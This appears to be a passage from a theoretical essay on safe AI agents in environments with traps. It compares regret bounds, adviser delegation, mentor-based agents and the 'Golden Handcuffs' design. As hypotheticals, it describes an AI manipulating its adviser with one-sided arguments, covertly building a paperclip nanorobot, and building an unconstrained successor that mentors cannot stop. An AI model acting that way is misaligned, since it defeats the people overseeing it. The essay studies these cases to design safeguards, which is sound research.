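The AI ends up doing much better than its adviser, which the theorem guarantees in general because Kosoy measures regret against the best policy in the true environment. The bound on regret shrinks as (1 − γ)^(1/4), so halving it requires the AI to plan 16 times as far ahead. The number of delegations grows as (1 − γ)^(−1/4), so over a horizon 16 times as long, the AI delegates about twice as many times in total but only an eighth as often per step.

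Delegations are rare because each one is informative. The AI delegates only when hypotheses with a probability of at least η disagree about what the adviser might do, so the adviser's choice is evidence against some of them. On average, each choice provides at least about ηs nats of information. The AI needs only ln N nats in total to identify the true hypothesis, so it should need at most about ln N/(ηs) delegations.

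The bound grows as N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses. If we ignore all other factors, an AI with 100 hypotheses would need a horizon of about 10¹⁶ steps, or over 300 million years at one step per second, to bring the bound down to 0.1. The panel shows that the actual regret can be far lower than the bound, but a list of hypotheses that covered everything a real adviser might know would have many more than 100 entries.

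Real advisers also make fatal mistakes. If the adviser has a 1 in 1,000 chance of pressing the fatal button each time, ten delegations carry a risk of about 1%. An earlier version of Kosoy's theory allows such mistakes if they become rare quickly enough as the AI plans further ahead. An adviser who is sincerely wrong is a more serious problem. The user who gave world X a probability of 0.9 when the true world was Y would press A, so an AI that delegated to this user would end up in Hell. The AI's subjective regret would be 0, but the adviser would not be sane by Kosoy's definition, so the theorem would not apply.

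### Plans that the adviser doesn't understand

Jessica Taylor questioned why we should expect such an adviser to exist. To avoid catastrophic actions while working with an advanced AI, the adviser would have to understand much of the AI's decision-making, including its models of the world.

Kosoy attributed this partly to hidden reasoning. What a person does next depends on their earlier thoughts as well as on what has happened. Even if the AI had acted exactly as the adviser would have, the adviser wouldn't have had the thoughts behind those actions and so couldn't continue the plan. Kosoy's solution is a "diary" in which the adviser writes down as much of their reasoning as possible. The diary counts as part of the environment, and since the AI acts only in ways the adviser might, it has to keep the diary too.

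Taylor replied that this covers only part of the problem, because the AI's actions also change the world. An adviser who doesn't understand nuclear reactors may not act sanely if the AI is partway through building one. The AI could explain the reactor in the diary first, but Taylor considered this essentially the same as requiring the AI to be transparent. Kosoy accepted the comparison but argued that developers wouldn't need a separate method to make the AI transparent. The adviser wouldn't build a reactor without seeing an explanation of it, so the AI wouldn't either.

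Rohin Shah, who also doubted that the AI would have the right hypotheses, raised a harder case in which the AI has learned that its goal is to maximize paperclips. It builds a complicated gadget that the adviser doesn't realize is a self-replicating nanorobot that will turn atoms into paperclips. Kosoy answered that an adviser would not do something strange and complicated without understanding it, so the AI couldn't do it either. The AI would first have to write an explanation that the adviser could have produced and would find convincing.

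This answer is good if building the gadget looks strange from the first step, but weaker if every step looks ordinary, such as ordering a part or running a test. The theorem assumes that the adviser avoids traps in every state, including states that only the AI could have brought about. An adviser who would unknowingly switch on the nanorobot violates that assumption, even if they are careful in familiar surroundings. Kosoy also concedes that the diary doesn't fully protect the adviser from manipulation, because the AI could write down every argument for its plan and none against it. Kosoy hoped to strengthen this protection with a form of debate.

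Shah asked whether delegation adds any safety beyond having a person review everything the AI does. Kosoy replied that the current theory is more or less a more efficient way of doing that, with a very conservative reviewer. In a less strict version, the AI could depart from the adviser's policy by a limited amount and would act roughly as the adviser would on a very good day.

Delegation can protect against some deliberate harm as well as accidents. When a malign hypothesis starts to mislead the AI, it conflicts with the true hypothesis about which action is safe, so the AI delegates, and the adviser's choice is evidence against the malign hypothesis. Delegation can also protect against corrupt states, in which the reward no longer reflects what people want. Kosoy has each hypothesis specify which states are corrupt, and treats those states as inescapable with a reward of zero. An adviser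 who stays out of corrupt states then keeps the AI out of them too. Both defenses require the true hypothesis to be among the hypotheses the AI considers.

Taylor also worried that an AI of this kind would have to give up on long-term predictions, since it can't test them easily. Kosoy agreed that traps make some questions impossible to settle by experiment. In those cases, the AI must rely on what it has learned from the adviser, which amounts to human judgment.

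### A mentor in place of a model of the world

Plaut and colleagues' agent doesn't need hypotheses about the world. It starts without knowing how its actions affect the world or what earns a reward, and there can be infinitely many states. It has a class of policies that must include the mentor's and be simple enough to learn by standard methods. It can also measure how far its current state is from states in which it asked for help before.

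When the agent asks, the mentor shows what they would do in the current state. The mentor doesn't have to act optimally, but the advice has to carry over to similar states, an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call "local generalization". If the agent follows advice from one state in another state a distance x away, the probabilities of what happens next can differ by at most Lx from what they would be if the mentor acted there, where L is a constant. For example, advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should be nearly right for a 3.1 mm spot.

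Regret here is the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's, when both start from the same state and then act separately. An agent that goes to Hell when its mentor would have gone to Heaven therefore has very high regret. But if the mentor presses the wrong button, the agent can follow the mentor into Hell and have zero regret.

The agent uses a standard learning algorithm to predict what the mentor would do. It takes the predicted action only if it has seen the mentor take the same action in a sufficiently similar state. Otherwise it asks the mentor for help and copies the mentor's action. It also occasionally asks for help at random, to improve its predictions.

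Suppose that a state is a single number between 0 and 1, and the agent runs for 10,000 steps. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound works out as follows:

- The agent treats two states as similar if they are within 0.01 of each other, so it needs about 100 questions per action to become familiar with the whole range.
- It asks about 1,000 more questions at random, which are enough to limit it to about ten wrong predictions in familiar states.
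- Each wrong prediction changes the probabilities of what happens next by at most 0.01L, so with L = 1 the total chance of serious harm is about 0.1.
- Such harm can cost the agent at most the reward from all 10,000 steps, so its regret is about 1,000, or 0.1 per step.

In general, the regret and the number of questions both grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Both therefore become negligible per step in the long run, but this can take a very long time:

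| Dimensions n | Growth of regret and questions | Steps until both are about 0.1 per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T^(3/4) | 10⁴ |
| 2 | T^(5/6) | 10⁶ |
| 10 | T^(21/22) | 10²² |

The numbers grow so fast because the agent has to ask about every region of the space. Plaut and colleagues suggest that data collected in advance could improve the bounds significantly. They acknowledge that having a perfect measure of similarity is like having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody knows how to build.

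*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025) considers an agent that tries only to avoid disaster. It shows that, in general, an algorithm either keeps asking for help at a constant rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. To have any chance of becoming self-sufficient, the agent therefore needs a restricted class of policies that contains the mentor's policy. This is another form of realizability, but it is easier to satisfy than Kosoy's because the class only has to describe what one person does in each state, not how the world works or why the person acts that way.

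The disadvantage is that the agent may never do better than its mentor. An AI that copies its mentor and presses A without reading the sign on the two-button panel has no regret by this measure, although it does have subjective regret. In Kosoy's theorem, the AI can approach the best possible reward even if its adviser acts optimally only occasionally.

A mentor may also be too expensive or unavailable. Plaut studies an agent that can abstain when a situation looks unfamiliar, instead of asking for help. The agent starts with a policy that works well in familiar situations and behaves unpredictably elsewhere. If its inputs come independently from a fixed distribution, its average regret still goes to zero. But if every input is far from anything familiar, the agent has no safe way to explore, and no algorithm can make its average regret go to zero.

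### An imagined penalty

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) give their agent a universal prior over computable environments. The agent is a version of AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes expected reward under such a prior and that no computer could run exactly. The true rewards are between 0 and 1, but the agent believes they could fall as low as −L, for some large L. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying something new and a lot to lose, so Ebtekar and Cohen compare its situation to golden handcuffs.

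The agent has one or more mentors, who can be people or trusted AI policies. They need to know a safe action whenever they take over, but they don't have to recognize every dangerous one. A mentor takes over in two cases:

- **Fear of the penalty.** The mentor acts whenever the best value the agent expects falls to −1 or below. If the agent gives a probability q to receiving −L forever, it can expect at most 1 − (L + 1)q. At L = 999, a probability of 0.2% is therefore enough to bring in the mentor.
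- **Exploration.** At step t, a randomly chosen mentor takes over with probability t^(−1/3), for ln t/(6(1 − γ)) steps. This lets the agent learn from strategies that it would not have tried itself.

The first of the paper's two main results, on capability, is that at nearly every step the agent can expect to do about as well as its best mentor would from the same point, or better. The number of exceptions in the first T steps grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3). The theorem requires the prior to include the true environment, but its bounds depend on the logarithm of that environment's prior probability, which is much milder than the dependence in ε/p. If the environment takes 1,000 bits to describe, the logarithm contributes a factor of about 693, while dividing by the probability would contribute a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

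The capability theorem doesn't rule out traps, because it compares the agent with a mentor who starts from wherever the agent already is.

The safety theorem fills this gap. It covers any event that a program of K bits can recognize in the history of actions and observations. If L is at least 2^(K+C), where C is a constant that doesn't depend on the event, the agent's own policy never triggers the event before a mentor does. The guarantee covers all sufficiently simple events at once, so nobody has to write the program or even think of the event.

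The proof uses a hypothesis under which the world behaves normally until the event first happens, after which every reward is −L. No observation before the event can count against this hypothesis. If the event is simple, the hypothesis has enough weight that the possible penalty outweighs anything the agent could gain. The careful operator's twin is a hypothesis of the same kind, but it makes dangerous new behavior look acceptable to an imitator, whereas this one makes the agent avoid such behavior.

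The agent may need more than one precedent before its own policy can trigger an event. If L is 100 times the minimum, the event has to happen nine times first.

The safety theorem holds for any history, regardless of the probability that the prior gives to the true environment. It holds even if no program in the prior describes the world correctly. An agent with such a prior could perform badly or call for help too often, but it would still not be the first to trigger a simple event.

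This protection can require a lot of help from mentors. Each extra bit in an event's description doubles the required L, so covering 30-bit events takes an L of at least a billion, even ignoring C. With that L, γ = 0.99 and an environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the expected number of steps on which the agent defers to a mentor to avoid the penalty is at most about 70 trillion. Because this bound is finite, such steps eventually become rare. Exploration also becomes less frequent, but slowly. At γ = 0.99, exploration would put mentors in charge for about 70% of steps around the millionth step and about 4% around the trillionth.

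Ebtekar and Cohen point out that the agent can't distinguish good new events from bad ones. It won't achieve anything that is easy to recognize but beyond the mentors' abilities. They also note that mentors inherit the results of everything the agent has done, so Taylor's objection applies here too. A mentor who would never have started building the reactor may have to take over when it is half finished. The agent might also build a successor without the same constraints, and the mentor might be unable to stop it.

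### Whether the adviser replaces the missing hypothesis

The three agents behave differently when nobody has told them that the warning lamp matters. In Kosoy's setting, suppose that B is the best action under every hypothesis on the AI's list, whether or not the lamp is on. Under each hypothesis, a sane adviser might then take B with the lamp on, so B passes the safety check. The AI takes B without asking for help and ruins the user.

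The result for Plaut and colleagues' agent depends on how it describes its state. If the description includes the lamp as a 0 or a 1, every state with the lamp on is at least 1 away from any state in which the mentor took B. That is too far to count as similar, so the agent asks the mentor, who takes A. The agent would ask even if none of the policies in its class depended on the lamp, though it might then have to ask almost every time the lamp came on. But if the description left out the lamp, the agent would see nothing unfamiliar and could take B.

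Ebtekar and Cohen's agent has a prior that includes every computable environment, so it can't leave out the lamp. "Taking B with the lamp on" is a simple event, so with a large enough L the agent won't do it unless a mentor has done it first.

Kosoy's theorem therefore solves the problem of traps but still needs realizability, and it also requires the prior to describe the adviser correctly. Plaut and colleagues assume realizability for the mentor's policy instead of the world, and their agent relies on a measure of similarity to decide when to ask. Only the safety theorem for Golden Handcuffs does not need a true hypothesis about either the world or the mentor. It still needs mentors who never cause the disaster themselves, including in situations that the AI has created. As with the Hippocratic principle, the standard of safety is what the person would have done, so an AI that meets it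 can still follow its adviser into a trap that neither recognizes.

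## Whether regret or Bayes-optimality is the right standard

An adviser can make low regret possible in a world with traps, but Jessica Taylor doubts that low regret is the right goal there. In 2018, Kosoy published a first research agenda whose central demand was a guarantee that the agent would do well in each world it considers possible, not only on average. Taylor objected that an AI making choices for a whole civilization should instead maximize expected utility under a good prior, as a Bayes-optimal agent does.

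Kosoy and Taylor first disagreed about how humanity avoids traps. Kosoy suggested that people live in a forgiving world, where one person or a small group can rarely ruin everything, so each human life is like one episode in a long learning process. Taylor replied that people avoid disasters by thinking, since nobody is born knowing that CFCs destroy the ozone layer, nobody could discover it alone in a lifetime, and nobody can learn to prevent nuclear war by trial and error. Kosoy pointed out that governments acted on CFCs only after some of the damage was visible.

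Suppose an AI assigns 5% probability to the hypothesis that a nuclear war would do good, perhaps by eliminating other dangerous technology for a long time. Taylor noted that an AI using Thompson sampling would then have a 5% chance of starting a war each time it sampled a new hypothesis. If its beliefs stayed the same, the chance of war would pass 50% after 14 samples. Suppose also that peace is worth 0.5, and that war is worth 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false. A Bayes-optimal AI would never start a war, because the expected value of war is 0.05 and that of peace is 0.5.

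Kosoy answered that a suitable agent would drop the pro-war hypothesis first, and sketched a rule for this. The agent multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by e^(−β × regret), where the regret is what its own policy would lose if that hypothesis were true, and β sets how optimistic the agent is. Its policy must in turn be close to the best one for the adjusted probabilities. A peaceful policy has regret 0.5 under the pro-war hypothesis, so at β = 10 that hypothesis's probability falls from 5% to about 0.04%.

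Taylor called this a hack, because the agent would assume that the world is favorable to it in general instead of in the specific ways that its knowledge supports. For example, in the two-button case with even odds and β = 10, an agent becomes more than 99.99% certain that whichever button it plans to press is the good one, without having observed anything.

### Agents that never try, and agents that try everything

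Kosoy's main argument is that people live in one universe, so doing well on average across imagined universes doesn't explain why intelligent agents succeed in this one. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* adds that evolution selected humans for gathering berries and running away from lions, yet they can also write code and design rockets. Kosoy takes this as a hint that intelligence comes with a more general guarantee. Taylor argues that agents succeed because evolution selected a prior that worked from among many simple ones. Kosoy replies that the existence of such a prior itself needs explaining, at least for agents with limited computing power.

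Kosoy also warns of "Bayesian paranoia". An agent that finds it plausible that lifting its left arm will send it to Hell will never lift the arm, and so never learn otherwise. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that this can happen even under a universal prior.

The construction starts with any universal prior and any computable policy, such as never lifting the left arm. It then adds one hypothesis, under which the world behaves as the original prior predicts until the agent departs from the policy, and every reward after that is 0. Suppose the new hypothesis gets 100 times as much weight as the original prior. While the arm stays down, both predict the same observations, so no evidence can change these odds. Lifting the arm is worth at most 1/101, because the agent can earn a reward afterwards only if the new hypothesis is false. The agent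 therefore keeps its arm down as long as it expects a utility of more than 0.01 from doing so.

The true environment is still in the prior, with about a hundredth of its former probability, which is roughly equivalent to adding seven bits to its description. The agent also learns to predict the results of its own actions correctly. But it can behave as badly as the policy someone chose for it. In Leike and Hutter's example, an agent earns a point for each bit it predicts correctly. A prior built around a policy that gets only every third bit right makes the agent do worse than random guessing. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, proves a version in which every environment has a counterpart that punishes departures from the chosen policy. Ebtekar and Cohen's agent relies on similar caution, but it has mentors who can try new things on its behalf.

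Such a prior is contrived, and Leike and Hutter call it unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Taylor accepts that specifying the right prior is hard and thinks learning theory might help people choose it. The result shows that Bayes-optimality guarantees very little until someone has chosen the prior well, but it doesn't show that a sensible prior would lead to bad behavior.

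*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) provides evidence for Taylor's view. It concerns agents that, in every computable environment, eventually do as well as possible from wherever they are. Leike and Hutter had listed the strong form of this standard as impossible, but *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes a bounded-horizon agent that meets it.

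Their proof starts with any plan that the agent might give up, such as jumping off a cliff. One computable environment looks exactly like the real world until the agent tries the plan once more, and then gives perfect rewards forever. An agent that must do well there too can never stop trying the plan. If each attempt carries a 1% risk of destruction, the chance of surviving 459 attempts is below 1%, and the chance of surviving an unlimited number is zero. The agent therefore either destroys itself or loses all access to anything that could destroy it, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation. The theorem assumes that the real world doesn't offer near-perfect rewards forever, but the conclusion holds for the known agents of this kind even if it does.

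Leike and Hutter's agent avoids trying anything new for fear of an imaginary Hell, while this one tries everything in search of an imaginary Heaven. Cohen and colleagues think it can be reasonable to stop exploring. As a child, one of them wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, but he never tested it, even though it bothered him that he might be missing out.

The theorem doesn't refute Kosoy, who doesn't require success in every computable environment. The two-button example already shows that to be impossible. Kosoy asks for low regret only within a class of environments where it is achievable, and measures regret as the agent plans further ahead, so early disasters still count. This guarantee covers the real world only if the real world belongs to such a class. Taylor expects that it doesn't, and would not trust an algorithm that is safe only if it does.

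### One agent with several amounts of regret

Traps and regret both depend on what we count as a separate hypothesis. In the button example, replacing the two possible worlds with a single world that contains a fair coin removed the regret. The agent's expected reward depends only on the overall probabilities of what will happen, but regret compares that reward with what the agent would get on average if it knew the true hypothesis, which depends on how we divide the prior into hypotheses.

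Suppose the good button leads to a room with the two slot machines, which pay 1 with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the bad button leads to Hell. The agent doesn't know which button is good or which machine is better, and all four combinations are equally likely. A very patient agent has an even chance of reaching the room, where it can learn to use the better machine, so it can expect an average reward of about 0.4.

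| What distinguishes the hypotheses | Value of knowing the true hypothesis | What the agent earns | Regret as γ goes to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The good button and the better machine | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| The good button only | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| The better machine only | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Nothing (a single hypothesis) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

The agent behaves the same way in every row. The third row is useful because its regret, which is positive for any γ below 1, measures how quickly the agent learns about the machines. Kosoy therefore treats the better machine as something the agent can learn and the good button as something it can't.

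In the last row, the only hypothesis is the agent's whole prior, so having no regret means being Bayes-optimal. The standards that Taylor and Kosoy defend are therefore two ends of one scale.

Subjective regret falls between them because it divides the AI's prior by user. Each possible user is one hypothesis, which includes whatever that user is unsure about, such as the coin. The benchmark is the Bayes-optimal policy for the user's beliefs, so the AI treats the outside world much as Taylor recommends and doesn't test a dangerous idea just because it might be right. The AI also inherits any paranoia the user has. If the user is nearly certain that lifting an arm leads to Hell, and the AI has no safe way to check, an AI with no subjective regret never lifts the arm.

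The AI has to learn which user it has, and here the criterion keeps Kosoy's stronger requirement. In the game with dangerous questions, suppose that every user in the AI's prior thinks the question is 99% likely to be ruinous. Asking is worth 0.009 and guessing is worth 0.5, so the Bayes-optimal AI guesses. Its average subjective regret is still 0.4, because it never finds out what its user wants. This AI would meet Taylor's standard but not a subjective regret bound. Kosoy told Taylor that even if theorists stopped using regret bounds to define intelligence, the bounds would still help guarantee that an AI learns its user's knowledge and values.

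### How hard it is to be Bayes-optimal

Without traps, Thompson sampling comes close to Bayes-optimality in time polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and hypotheses, but traps make even approximating the Bayes-optimal policy NP-hard.

An example with a row of 100 switches shows why. The agent sets each switch once, in order. Each hypothesis specifies three settings, such as switch 4 up, switch 17 down and switch 60 up. The agent goes to Heaven as soon as it makes any one of them, or to Hell after the last switch if it makes none. Every hypothesis is deterministic and needs only 102 states.

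If the hypotheses are equally likely, the agent's chance of Heaven is the share of them that its settings satisfy. Deciding whether some row of settings satisfies them all is 3-SAT, which is NP-complete. If no row satisfies all m hypotheses, the chance is at most 1 − 1/m, so an efficient method that always came closer than 1/m to the best policy's chance would solve 3-SAT. Random settings satisfy seven-eighths of the hypotheses on average. Johan Håstad proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can guarantee a share that exceeds seven-eighths by any fixed amount, even when some row satisfies every hypothesis.

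Planning is hard in this example because the list of hypotheses is long. With three deterministic hypotheses, a planner can keep track of where the agent would be under each one, which means tracking about a million combinations of states. With 100 hypotheses, there are more than 10²⁰⁰ combinations. When the hypotheses involve chance, planning can be hard with only two. *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (2014) shows that a planning problem with two such environments is NP-hard, even if the agent can never return to an earlier state.

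In 2023, Kosoy asked whether the problem might be harder than the problems in NP, which would make good approximations less likely. It isn't harder if the hypotheses are deterministic and the number of steps is limited. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026) proves that getting the best result in the worst of several possible environments is an NP-complete problem if the environments are deterministic. The proof treats a random choice among the environments as one larger deterministic problem, so it also covers a Bayesian agent that wants the best average result.

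If the environments involve chance, the problem that Bovy and colleagues study is PSPACE-complete, which most theorists expect to be much harder. *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* (2023) shows that deciding whether a single policy can reach a target with probability 1 in every environment is also PSPACE-complete. Such a policy may also need memory that grows exponentially with the number of environments. An average of probabilities equals 1 only if all of them do, so a Bayesian who asks whether the average chance of success can be 1 faces the same difficulty. These results concern exact answers, and approximate ones may be easier to compute.

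Some cases are easier. *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs* (Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2024) gives an algorithm that takes only slightly more than polynomial time if an agent following the optimal policy can tell the environments apart. Traps often prevent this, since the two button worlds look identical until it is too late. Kosoy's own standard doesn't avoid the problem either, because even checking whether a prior with traps is learnable is NP-hard.

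### Two attempts at a workable standard

Kosoy has proposed two standards that might be easier to meet than Bayes-optimality and still allow for traps. One is the "expanding safety envelope", in which an agent starts from actions it already knows are safe and uses them to discover others:

1. Each hypothesis marks some actions as safe. In every state, these include at least one action that is best in the long run.
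2. The agent explores at random, using only actions that all of its remaining hypotheses mark as safe.
3. Its observations rule out some hypotheses, which may add new actions to the safe set. The agent then explores again.

The agent has to do nearly as well as the best policy that uses only actions it can discover to be safe in this way. On the panel with a sign, reading the sign is safe in both worlds, and one of the buttons becomes safe afterwards. Without the sign, neither button is ever certain to be safe, and the method fails. Kosoy argues that people can check efficiently whether the method will fail for a given list of hypotheses.

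This caution can reduce the AI's reward, as in the warning lamp example. Suppose the AI considers two hypotheses: that taking B with the lamp on is ruinous, and that B always gives a reward of 0.9, whether the lamp is on or off. Taking A is safe under both hypotheses, and so is taking B when the lamp is off. The AI therefore takes B only when the lamp is off, and gets a reward of 0.87 per step. If B is also safe when the lamp is on, the AI never finds out, but it loses only 0.03 per step.

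This works because the list is short and includes the true hypothesis. A universal prior includes, for every action, some hypothesis under which that action leads to Hell, so no action would count as safe. Designers would have to discard enough improbable hypotheses to make the method work, and might discard the true one. Kosoy has left open how to find the most probable set of hypotheses for which the method works, though an approximate answer may be possible. The general principle is to be optimistic about questions that can be settled with little loss and pessimistic about those that can be settled only with great loss. This would rule out starting a nuclear war to learn its effects.

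Kosoy's other proposal uses metacognitive agents, which can run programs and learn from the results. Suppose an agent can quickly simulate its own prior but can't calculate the best policy for it. It can practice in the simulation, where entering Hell only uses up computing time, and look for patterns. In the switches example, it might notice that alternating up and down satisfies every hypothesis it samples. It would then have a good policy for this row of switches without solving 3-SAT in general.

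Kosoy calls a pattern of this kind a metahypothesis. It can be an incomplete hypothesis, for example one that only specifies which actions are safe. The agent plans with the best metahypothesis it has found and keeps searching as its beliefs about the world change. The guarantee is opportunistic, meaning that if the agent's beliefs ever allow a useful simplification, the agent should find and use it. This guarantee is stronger than we can expect from an agent that can't study its own computations, but weaker than Bayes-optimality, which in effect requires the agent to already know the output of every relevant program.

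This is still a sketch of a model, without a proof that covers realistic agents. If the switches had no pattern, the guarantee would be very weak. It also doesn't correct a bad prior. An agent whose prior made it paranoid about raising its left arm would still keep the arm down, and would only reach that decision more efficiently.

### What would settle the dispute

Taylor and Kosoy agree on much of what makes the world forgiving of mistakes. Taylor points out that the laws of physics are the same everywhere, that they act locally, and that the predictable effects of most actions fade with distance and time. Kosoy finds these principles reasonable, and thinks several of them amount to assuming that humanity can recover from its mistakes as long as nobody applies too much optimization power. An advanced AI would apply a great deal of it, so the assumption is least reliable in the case that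 matters most to a theory of AI safety. Kosoy admits that the assumption isn't a good sign for humanity's chances of surviving AI.

A theorem could settle much of the disagreement. It would have to prove that an agent with limited computing power has low regret, starting from an assumption about the world that doesn't just restate that the prior is learnable. People could then check whether the assumption holds for nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and AI itself. If it did, Kosoy could explain why the agent succeeds in the actual world, which good average performance can't explain. If every such assumption failed for these dangers, Taylor would be right that regret is the wrong standard for choices on this scale.

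Taylor's position also needs a theorem, for which someone would have to describe a prior suitable for the real world and an efficient algorithm that always gets a definite fraction of the Bayes-optimal policy's expected utility. Kosoy would also like a proof that no efficient algorithm can do much better. The switches example shows that this fraction can't be close to 1 for every prior, so the proof would have to use specific properties of the prior.

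A definition of safety based on subjective regret takes the user's beliefs as given, so it doesn't have to explain why those beliefs suit the world. But it does require the AI to learn them, which Bayes-optimality under the AI's own prior doesn't ensure. For this narrower purpose, the test is whether theorists can find a class of users that is broad enough to include real people and for whom safe questions are informative enough to bring the AI's average subjective regret to zero.
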